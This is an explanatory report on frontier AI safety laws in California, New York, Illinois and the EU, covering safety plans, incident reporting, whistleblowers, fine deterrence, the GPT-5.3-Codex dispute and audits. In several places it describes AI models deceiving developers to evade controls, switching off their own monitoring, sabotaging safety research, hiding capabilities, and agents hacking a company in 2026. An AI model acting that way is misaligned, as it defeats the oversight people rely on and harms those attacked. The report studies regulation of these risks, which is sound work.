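A company can also limit a promise's legal force by putting it in a different document, such as the voluntary policies that OpenAI and Anthropic kept alongside their legal frameworks. The duty to comply applies to the framework a company publishes under the act, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably not enforceable in the same way, although the ban on misleading statements would still cover what the company says about it. This could matter a good deal, since SaferAI's researchers knew of both Anthropic documents and scored the voluntary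 one because it was more comprehensive.

### How New York, Illinois and the European Union differ

New York's plan covers the same ten topics, but the company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The wording comes from New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. It is unclear how much difference the extra words will make. The law firm Morrison Foerster treats the two states' plans as identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A New York regulator could still cite the words "in detail" when sending back a vague plan, which would be harder for a California official to do.

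New York will also have a regulator with more power than California's to add to the law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and consider requiring companies to report or publish more, including by sending it their plans. Companies must send internal-use summaries every three months unless they agree on another schedule with the office, whereas in California a company can choose another schedule itself. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California gave its agency no comparable power to make rules, and that the New York department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade. New York could therefore have considerably stricter requirements than California without passing another law.

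New York, like Illinois, also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement listing their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Filing companies share the cost of running the new office.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps California's ten topics and its word "approaches". Besides the yearly audit, it adds a requirement that large developers make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, which should make companies' claims easier to check and compare. As in New York, developers need the state agency's agreement to use a different schedule for internal-use summaries.

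In California, New York and Illinois, a company may be able to meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois is the only one of the three where a company could satisfy the entire act this way, but the federal standard would also have to require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

The European Code of Practice differs much more. Under European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with severe risks, a company must decide how much risk is acceptable and justify the answer. Its plan has to describe:

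- the criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, divided into tiers, and the reasons for them;
- the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier;
- when it expects to have a model in a higher tier than any it has built so far, with the assumptions behind the estimate;
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model;
- who in the company is responsible for managing each part of the process.

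The state laws have no equivalent to the forecasts. A company can give them as ranges or probabilities, and they could be very useful to a regulator because they would provide some warning before a more dangerous kind of model arrived.

Before the company puts a model on the European market, it must carry out a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable under its own criteria. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company must also run lighter tests during development, at points it has set in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. SB 53 does not require this cycle of assessment and safeguards. As ARI points out, a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, and the act itself would not require a response. The company would have to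 act only if its own plan said it would.

In Europe the main reader of the plan is the AI Office. The company must also send the Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. The public may see much less, since companies commit to publishing summaries of their plans and reports only "as necessary", according to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Each time a company updates its plan, it must add a dated entry explaining what changed and why.

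The Code also requires a plan to be and remain "state-of-the-art", so the minimum standard changes as methods improve. If other developers adopt a clearly better way of testing for biological risks, a signatory should not keep using an older one. An introductory clause allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. These duties bind only companies that sign the Code, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act.

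### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

The original version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set a minimum by banning deployments that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
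|---|---|---|
| Deploying a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Whatever the company's plan promises |
| Content of the plan | "Reasonable" protections that would appropriately reduce the risk if they worked | A detailed account of how the company handles ten topics |
| Test records | Enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests | Summaries of assessments and results |
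| State access to the plan | Almost unredacted, on request | The published plan, unless the new office requires more |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |

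The ban would also have covered a company's own use of a model, because the 2025 bill included that in its definition of "deploy", except for purposes such as training and testing. A company that wanted to use a dangerous model to write its own software, for example, would have had to consider whether the risk was unreasonable. The amended act counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it.

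The 2025 bill also covered smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's outputs. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if the larger model did and its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended act has no separate rule for distilled models, so one that used fewer than 10^26 operations may fall outside it.

The new text also adds requirements that companies publish transparency reports and submit summaries of internal risks, and it lets the new office make rules. It now covers the risk of a model evading human control, which the 2025 bill did not list as a separate route to critical harm. Overall, the state will learn more about the risks but has given up its power to object to a company's decision to release a model.

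Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly lists a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protections among the things the 2026 amendment removed. Neither appears in the bill that passed in June 2025, so they probably come from an earlier draft.

Hochul wrote in a memorandum, which DWT quotes, that the original bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The complaint was reasonable, because the bill did not define "unreasonable" and a developer would have had to guess how small a chance of a hundred deaths the attorney general would accept. Legislators could have defined the term or let the new office issue guidance on it. Instead, they replaced the requirement with ten topics, which make it clearer what a company must discuss but not what it must do.

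### The missing minimum

ARI had praised the original New York bill for the provisions that the state then removed. It objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a safety plan, so a company could declare, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it considers them unimportant. The company could also drop any commitment by publishing an update.

The claim about doing nothing is slightly too strong. The act defines a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could argue that a page in which a developer refuses to do any of this isn't a framework. The law also fixes which risks a plan must address. Cohere left radiological and nuclear weapons out of its voluntary plan because it found the research on them too immature. A large frontier developer in California could not leave out nuclear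 weapons, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes them.

However, a weak plan is a more realistic danger than an empty one. A developer might set a threshold so high that none of its models will reach it for years, or promise to "consider" safeguards when one does. Either plan would count as describing the developer's approach, and the state could not demand a better one. ARI is right about this, and the Assembly committee's analysis supports its reading.

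The usual reply is that fixed minimums would soon be out of date. Europe's threshold for the largest models, 10^25 operations, shows how fast this can happen. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. Only a handful of models had exceeded the threshold when the AI Act passed, but the experts cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years. The threshold only decides who the law covers, and a required score on a particular safety test would probably go out of date even faster, because new models soon make old tests too easy. An outdated minimum could also do harm if companies treated it as all they needed to do.

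ARI largely accepts that rules go out of date, so the disagreement is mainly about who should update them. It criticises SB 53 for relying on the legislature to make changes. The Department of Technology makes recommendations each year, but they concern only the act's definitions, and the legislature has to adopt them. ARI thinks an active state legislature may manage this, but that Congress could take years. It therefore wants a federal agency to be able to change what plans must contain and to set standards, drawing on the best practices that emerge from companies' commitments.

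Europe's "state-of-the-art" rule is another way to keep minimum requirements up to date, but it depends on officials knowing what the state of the art is. The Code's drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and offering technical experts much higher pay. They also warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. A standard based on what the best companies do can also weaken if they all become less careful. SaferAI's researchers raise a similar worry about companies' own plans, because several plans measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released.

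The argument that rules become outdated is strong against numerical limits and required techniques, but much weaker against requirements that have little to do with the technology. New York's original bill would have made a company name senior staff responsible for compliance, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and show the state its plan with almost no redactions. None of these requirements would have become obsolete when companies changed how they train models. A legislature could have kept them and still let companies set every threshold.

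### How researchers have scored the plans

Voluntary plans show what companies write when there is no required minimum. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 plans that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised to publish a plan but had not.

The researchers used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

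- risk identification, or how the company finds out what could go wrong;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how it decides how much risk is too much;
- risk treatment, or what it does to reduce the risk;
- risk governance, or who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Plans scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% for not mentioning the subject, 50% for covering it in moderate detail, and 100% for meeting the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more then reviewed the results for consistency.

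| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
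| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, based on the practices of industries that have managed serious hazards for decades, and they expected a young industry to fall short of it. The median therefore does not mean that the typical company does 18% of what safety requires.

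A more useful figure is the "peer ceiling", which combines the best score that any of the 12 companies earned on each criterion. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would reach 54%, three times the median. Each of these practices already appears in at least one company's plan, so it is hard to argue that any of them is impossible. Adopting all of them would take more resources than adopting a few, and some may suit one company better than another. But the gap suggests that a regulator could ask for considerably more than most plans contain without inventing anything new. The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%.

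SB 53 requires a plan to discuss some of the areas where companies scored lowest. Companies must describe their thresholds, but none scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. A clear statement might give a number of deaths for a biological risk or a sum of money for a cyberattack. Most plans used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. The act also requires plans to cover internal governance, but seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive in charge of risk.

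Other weaknesses fall outside the ten topics. No company had a real process for discovering kinds of danger that nobody had listed in advance, and all scored 10% or less for this. None published estimates of how likely or how severe its risk scenarios were. Meta did better than most at describing concrete scenarios, such as a model that breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. This gives a reader a better idea of what the company is testing for than a general reference to "cyber risk" does.

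The researchers checked whether a plan included a commitment, but did not judge whether the commitment was any good. A company could score well for having a threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model. The study also covers only what companies wrote, so it would give a low score to a careful company that publishes little and a high score to one that makes impressive promises and breaks them. SaferAI had also helped write the third-placed plan, from G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

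Small differences in rank therefore mean little. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch rated companies' wider safety work, while SaferAI rated only their plans and marked Google DeepMind down for vague wording.

The scores also come from before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot measure whether the law has improved the plans. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 plan, which the company has since replaced. Companies now have to address all ten topics, which should fill some of the gaps. But the threat of a penalty also gives them a reason to use the vague language that the researchers marked down. If a company writes that it "may consider" pausing development, it has covered the topic, and it would be hard to show that it had broken its word.

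## How companies are held to their plans

A company can break its safety plan without anyone outside noticing. It might skip a promised test, or start using a model before the promised safeguards are ready. Officials can punish a breach only if they learn of it and can prove it. They depend mainly on the company's own reports and tips from its staff to find out.

### Reporting incidents

Every frontier developer covered by California's act, large or small, must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". The definition in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text, covers four kinds of event:

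- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

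Only the item on deception can cover a near miss. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report until the theft led to an injury, and by then the weights might have been copied widely. Many cyberattacks also fall outside the definition because they injure nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models hacked another company.

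The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

New York and Illinois keep the 24-hour rule but cut the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. In New York, when that period starts may matter as much as its shorter length. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72 hours when a developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose a company sees in its logs on 1 June that a model has switched off its own monitoring, and investigators confirm on 20 June that it did so deceptively.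 If the logs alone were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York deadline would be 4 June. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 June and so had until 5 July to report it.

The European Code of Practice sets deadlines according to the type of harm. METR lists them as follows.

| Event | Deadline for reporting to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
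| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Any death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to someone's health or fundamental rights, or to property or the environment | 15 days |

This list includes much smaller harms than the American ones, and a company must report stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must explain the root cause and what the company has done about it. California and New York allow a developer to amend its first report but do not require follow-up.

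In the United States the public will see little of what developers report. Developers confidentially submit incident reports and summaries of internal risks to California's emergency office (Cal OES) through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly report on incidents, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. New York's equivalent begins a year later. The laws cover so few companies that even an anonymous description could reveal which one was involved, so these reports may have to be vague.

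Members of the public can also report incidents, which could help when a company doesn't know what its model has done or doesn't want to disclose it. But the emergency office has to review only developers' reports and may ignore those from the public. The Carnegie report describes how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

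The system still depends heavily on companies reporting themselves. According to METR, SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under those provisions. Large developers do face a fine, but they may fear it less than the consequences of reporting, since a report gives the state a starting point for an investigation.

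### Whistleblowers and their limits

Staff can reveal breaches that no incident report would cover. For example, if a plan promises that an internal committee will review test results before each release, only people inside the company know whether the committee met.

California protects two groups of employees who report safety concerns. Those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, and the company may not punish them for it or use a contract to keep them quiet. Other employees based in California are protected more narrowly, under general labour law, if they reasonably believe that their employer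 has violated a statute. That includes a breach of SB 53, and therefore a breach of the company's own plan.

This leaves out people who are likely to notice problems. An engineer who trains models but has no formal role in managing risk might conclude that a new model could help someone build a weapon. If the company's plan sets its threshold too high to cover the model, the company may have broken no law, and the engineer would then have neither protection. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments to the bill.

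The remedies are also limited. Employees can enforce their rights in court or through an administrative action, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they can obtain only injunctions and attorneys' fees. A court could order a company to stop retaliating, but the act would not compensate the employee for a damaged career. An AI researcher who speaks up could also lose valuable unvested shares.

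Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. This is useful when managers don't know about a problem, but much less useful when they caused it.

Illinois goes further than California in one respect. It amended its general whistleblower law to bar retaliation for a good-faith disclosure of any violation of the act, without listing who may receive the disclosure. METR thinks this may protect an employee who goes to the press. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law. A separate EU directive gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, and the EU's AI Office runs an online tool for tips. Most leading developers are American, so the directive probably covers only a minority of their staff.

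### What officials can demand

SB 53 gives the state no right to test models, but the attorney general can subpoena the documents needed to confirm a tip. In September 2026, the attorney general's office served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models. The office said it was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

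A subpoena works slowly if the company resists. The state later alleged that OpenAI had answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Officials also need to know roughly what to ask for, which is difficult if they have never seen how a company tests its models.

New York will start with little more information than California has, because legislators removed the state's right to see almost unredacted plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that companies will send their reports to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, not to the attorney general. The office's rules could make up for some of the lost information. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the rules could require more information after a critical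 safety incident. Such a requirement might resemble Europe's follow-up reports.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, to demand documents from a developer and evaluate its models, directly or through experts it appoints. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. European officials can therefore check a claim about what a model can do by testing it. From 2028, audits should give Illinois another way to find broken promises.

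### The penalties and who imposes them

| Jurisdiction | Maximum for breaking the plan or hiding an incident | Penalty for operating without a current disclosure statement |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | No statement required |
| New York | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois | Similar to California's, according to METR | $1,000 a day |
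| European Union | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the AI Act | No statement required |

The European Code of Practice is voluntary, so a company that breaks a promise in its plan does not automatically break the AI Act. But the breach would be good evidence that the company has failed to assess or reduce a risk as the Act requires. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. None of the American acts gives a state official that power.

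In California, enforcement depends on the attorney general, who has many other laws to enforce. The office has to choose to bring a case, gather evidence and persuade a judge. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that penalties depend on the severity of the offence, so even a successful case may bring in less than $1 million. No state official is responsible for telling a company in advance whether its reading of its own plan is acceptable.

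New York divides the work between the new office and the attorney general. The large developers fund the office through fees, which should protect its budget from competing demands on state funds. Its staff will also read reports from the same few companies every year, which ought to make them better at spotting a bad report.

The office can impose only the $1,000-a-day penalty itself, after giving notice and holding a hearing. This penalty applies to companies that operate without a current disclosure statement, submit false information in one or fail to pay their share of the costs. Penalties for a broken plan or an unreported incident require a lawsuit by the attorney general. The office must consider passing reports on to the attorney general but does not have to pass them on. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, so nobody else can bring a case that the attorney general declines.

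The European Commission can investigate a company and fine it without first winning a lawsuit, although the company can challenge the fine in court. Having one body do both avoids the delay of handing over a case, but a shortage of technical staff at the Commission's AI Office would weaken the whole process.

### When is a fine large enough?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

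*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay, *F* is the size of the fine and *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule. A $1 million fine with a 25% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $250,000. It should deter a breach worth $200,000 but not one worth $300,000.

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million roughly every 53 minutes and $1,000 about every three seconds. If such a company has promised in its plan to add a safeguard that will take four more weeks to finish, and the new model would bring in $25 million a week, waiting would cost it $100 million in revenue. If $40 million of that would be profit, the company would keep that profit by breaking its promise and releasing the model now.

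Under California's law, a single violation costs at most $1 million, so the company would come out $39 million ahead even if it were certain to pay. The state would have to prove more than 40 separate violations, each penalized at the maximum, to remove the gain, or more than 160 if the company had only a one-in-four chance of paying. New York's higher penalty for repeated violations lowers the number to 15 if payment is certain, which is still a lot for one early release.

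Neither figure is impossible, because a plan contains many promises and a company might break several at once. New York's act does not specify whether a breach that lasts 100 days counts as one violation or as 100. If a court counted each day separately, the law would be far more powerful than its headline figures suggest.

In the European Union the maximum fine for this company would be $300 million, or about 11 days of revenue. The expected fine would exceed the gain from the breach as long as the chance of paying is above 13%. The advantage comes mostly from tying the fine to turnover, so that it grows with the company. But regulators do not always impose the maximum. If the company expected a fine of $30 million, a tenth of the maximum, it would profit from the breach even if it were sure to pay.

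The chance of paying is also lower than the chance of detection, because after someone notices the breach, an official has to pursue it and the case has to succeed. If each of these three steps has an even chance, the company pays one time in eight. At those odds, even the maximum European fine would have an expected cost of $37.5 million, slightly less than the gain.

California's penalty works better for duties that cost little to meet. A large developer already has most of the material for a transparency report and can publish it at little cost, so an expected fine of $250,000 may well be enough to make it comply. The law is weakest where keeping a promise means delaying or limiting a valuable product, and those promises are the most likely to prevent a disaster.

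A company that breaks its plan can lose customers as well as pay fines. If a public finding that the same company had broken its plan cost it 1% of its annual revenue in lost contracts, it would lose $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum fine. With a 50% chance of being publicly caught, the expected cost would be about $50 million, and the early release would no longer be profitable. Nobody knows whether customers would react so strongly, but the calculation suggests that California would gain more from making breaches easier to prove and publicise than from doubling its fine.

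### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the act took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company was not certain the model could do this but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations.

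The High rating mattered because the framework tied safeguards to it. One set is meant to stop criminals from misusing a model, and OpenAI described at length how it had applied those. The dispute was about another set, meant to guard against the model itself. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as safeguards to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities.

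The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. On that reading, OpenAI had broken its plan and therefore the law.

OpenAI replied that the rating alone did not trigger the requirement. It conceded in a note in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal deployment of such a model needed the safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the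 result. It promised to make the condition more explicit in later versions of the framework.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that if OpenAI thought its rules were unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

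OpenAI's system card contains mixed evidence about the model's autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a separate test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. So even if OpenAI read the framework correctly, it had made the safeguards depend on something it could not measure well.

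The card is clearer about whether OpenAI had the disputed safeguards. The company had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, but the system reviewed activity afterwards and could not block it. OpenAI admitted that such monitoring fell short of what a formal safety case for internal use would need. If the Midas Project was right about what the framework required, OpenAI probably broke its plan.

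If a safety plan's wording is unclear, a court would have to decide whether to read it in favor of the company or the state. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but they often give the accused the benefit of the doubt when the state seeks a penalty. Both approaches could apply to a safety plan, because the company writes it and the state can seek a penalty for violating it. No court has yet ruled on how to read one.

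SB 53's good-faith exception covers false or misleading statements, but not the duty to comply with the plan. An honest misreading of the plan by OpenAI could therefore still be a violation, although it might lead to a smaller fine.

A company must publish and justify a new version of its plan only when it makes a material change. Explaining what it always meant is not a change, so companies have a reason to present changes as clarifications. To challenge such a claim, the state would need evidence of what the company originally intended, most of which would be in the company's own files.

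The strongest point against OpenAI is its own note, published the same day as the test results, explaining what it meant by the autonomy condition. The company would not have needed to explain this if the framework had stated the condition clearly. But the dispute also shows how much control the law leaves with the company. OpenAI wrote the commitment, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. To win, California would have had to challenge the company's interpretation and perhaps also its technical judgement, for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

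A regulator could prevent some of these disputes by requiring companies to settle ambiguities before release, or by announcing that it will read unclear promises in the more protective way. New York's office may be able to do this through its rules, but California would probably need new legislation.

### Has any company been penalised?

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. By early December 2026, no lawsuit or penalty over that release had become public.

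In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, which should be easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to meet the new legal requirements, OpenAI promised to assess every new model for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It also promised to assign each model a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

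OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for risks both documents cover, but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

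SB 53 makes the omission hard to defend, because a transparency report must include the results of the assessments a company made under its plan. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control, it should probably have reported it. If it did not, it seems to have broken its promise to assign one. The company could argue that its other safety tests amounted to the same assessment, but readers can at least see that the tiers are missing. In the February dispute, by contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could say for certain what the company had promised.

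These allegations had not led to a known penalty by early December either. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, but over the hacking incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another statute, so SB 53 might still play some part in the case.

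The European Commission's inquiries into AI developers had not led to a public fine under the AI Act by then, and the New York and Illinois acts were not yet in force. Penalties under safety plan laws remain untested so far. The first accusations came from a small non-profit that compared published documents, which it could do only because California requires companies to publish them.

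## Independent audits of safety plans

An auditor checks what a company says against the company's private records and reports the result to people who cannot see those records. The Midas Project had only published documents to work from when it accused OpenAI of breaking its safety plan. Cooley describes Illinois as the first American state to require yearly audits of frontier developers. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

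### Procedure and substance

Suppose a company promises in its safety plan that ten outside biologists will spend two weeks before each release trying to get weapons advice out of the model, and that it will delay the release if any of them succeeds. In an audit of procedure, the auditor would check the contracts, dates and biologists' reports to see whether the company did what it promised. In an audit of substance, the auditor would judge whether ten people and two weeks are enough to find a serious weakness, and might bring in other biologists to look for one. A company could pass an audit of procedure even if its model were dangerous, or fail one with a safe model because it released the model a day before the two weeks were up.

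It is easier to audit whether a developer followed its safety plan than whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the plan supplies the standard. But such an audit can't be more demanding than the plan. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input", since a company that never asks an expert has still kept it. American meat inspectors had the same problem when they checked plants against poor safety plans.

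An audit that judges the substance of a safety plan needs a standard from outside the plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against regulations and the best practice in the industry. The audit would cover the whole company, because a good test result for one model reveals little about how well staff guard the weights, how managers decide on a release, or what the company does with models it never sells. Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain business from such audits.

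The same paper grades audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now an auditor can catch carelessness and some dishonesty but cannot guarantee catching a developer determined to hide something.

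### What Illinois will require from 2028

The audit duty in SB 315 starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with one section of the act. According to the text from the Illinois General Assembly, that section requires the company to write and follow a safety plan, and sets rules on transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and misleading statements. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore check whether a company followed its own plan for handling incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported them to the state on time.

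The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor a limited role in assessing the substance of a company's safety claims. If a company has announced that its model poses little catastrophic risk, the auditor has to consider whether the company's evidence supports that claim, but does not have to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The company chooses its own auditor without needing state approval. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie the fee to the result. However, the act does not limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, or prevent the auditor's employees from later working for the company.

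The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may protect its secrets by insisting that the auditor read these materials on company premises and take no notes or copies away. The act does not mention a right to test the model. An auditor could argue that it needs to test the model to check a claim in a transparency report, but the company could answer that its test records are enough.

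The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the company could do better;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have real authority;
- who carried out the audit, how they managed conflicts of interest, what methods they used and what kind of information they saw.

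Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company makes the redactions, though an auditor can check the following year whether they were necessary. Officials may ask to see the report, but the act entitles them only to the redacted version. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records law, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps by subpoena.

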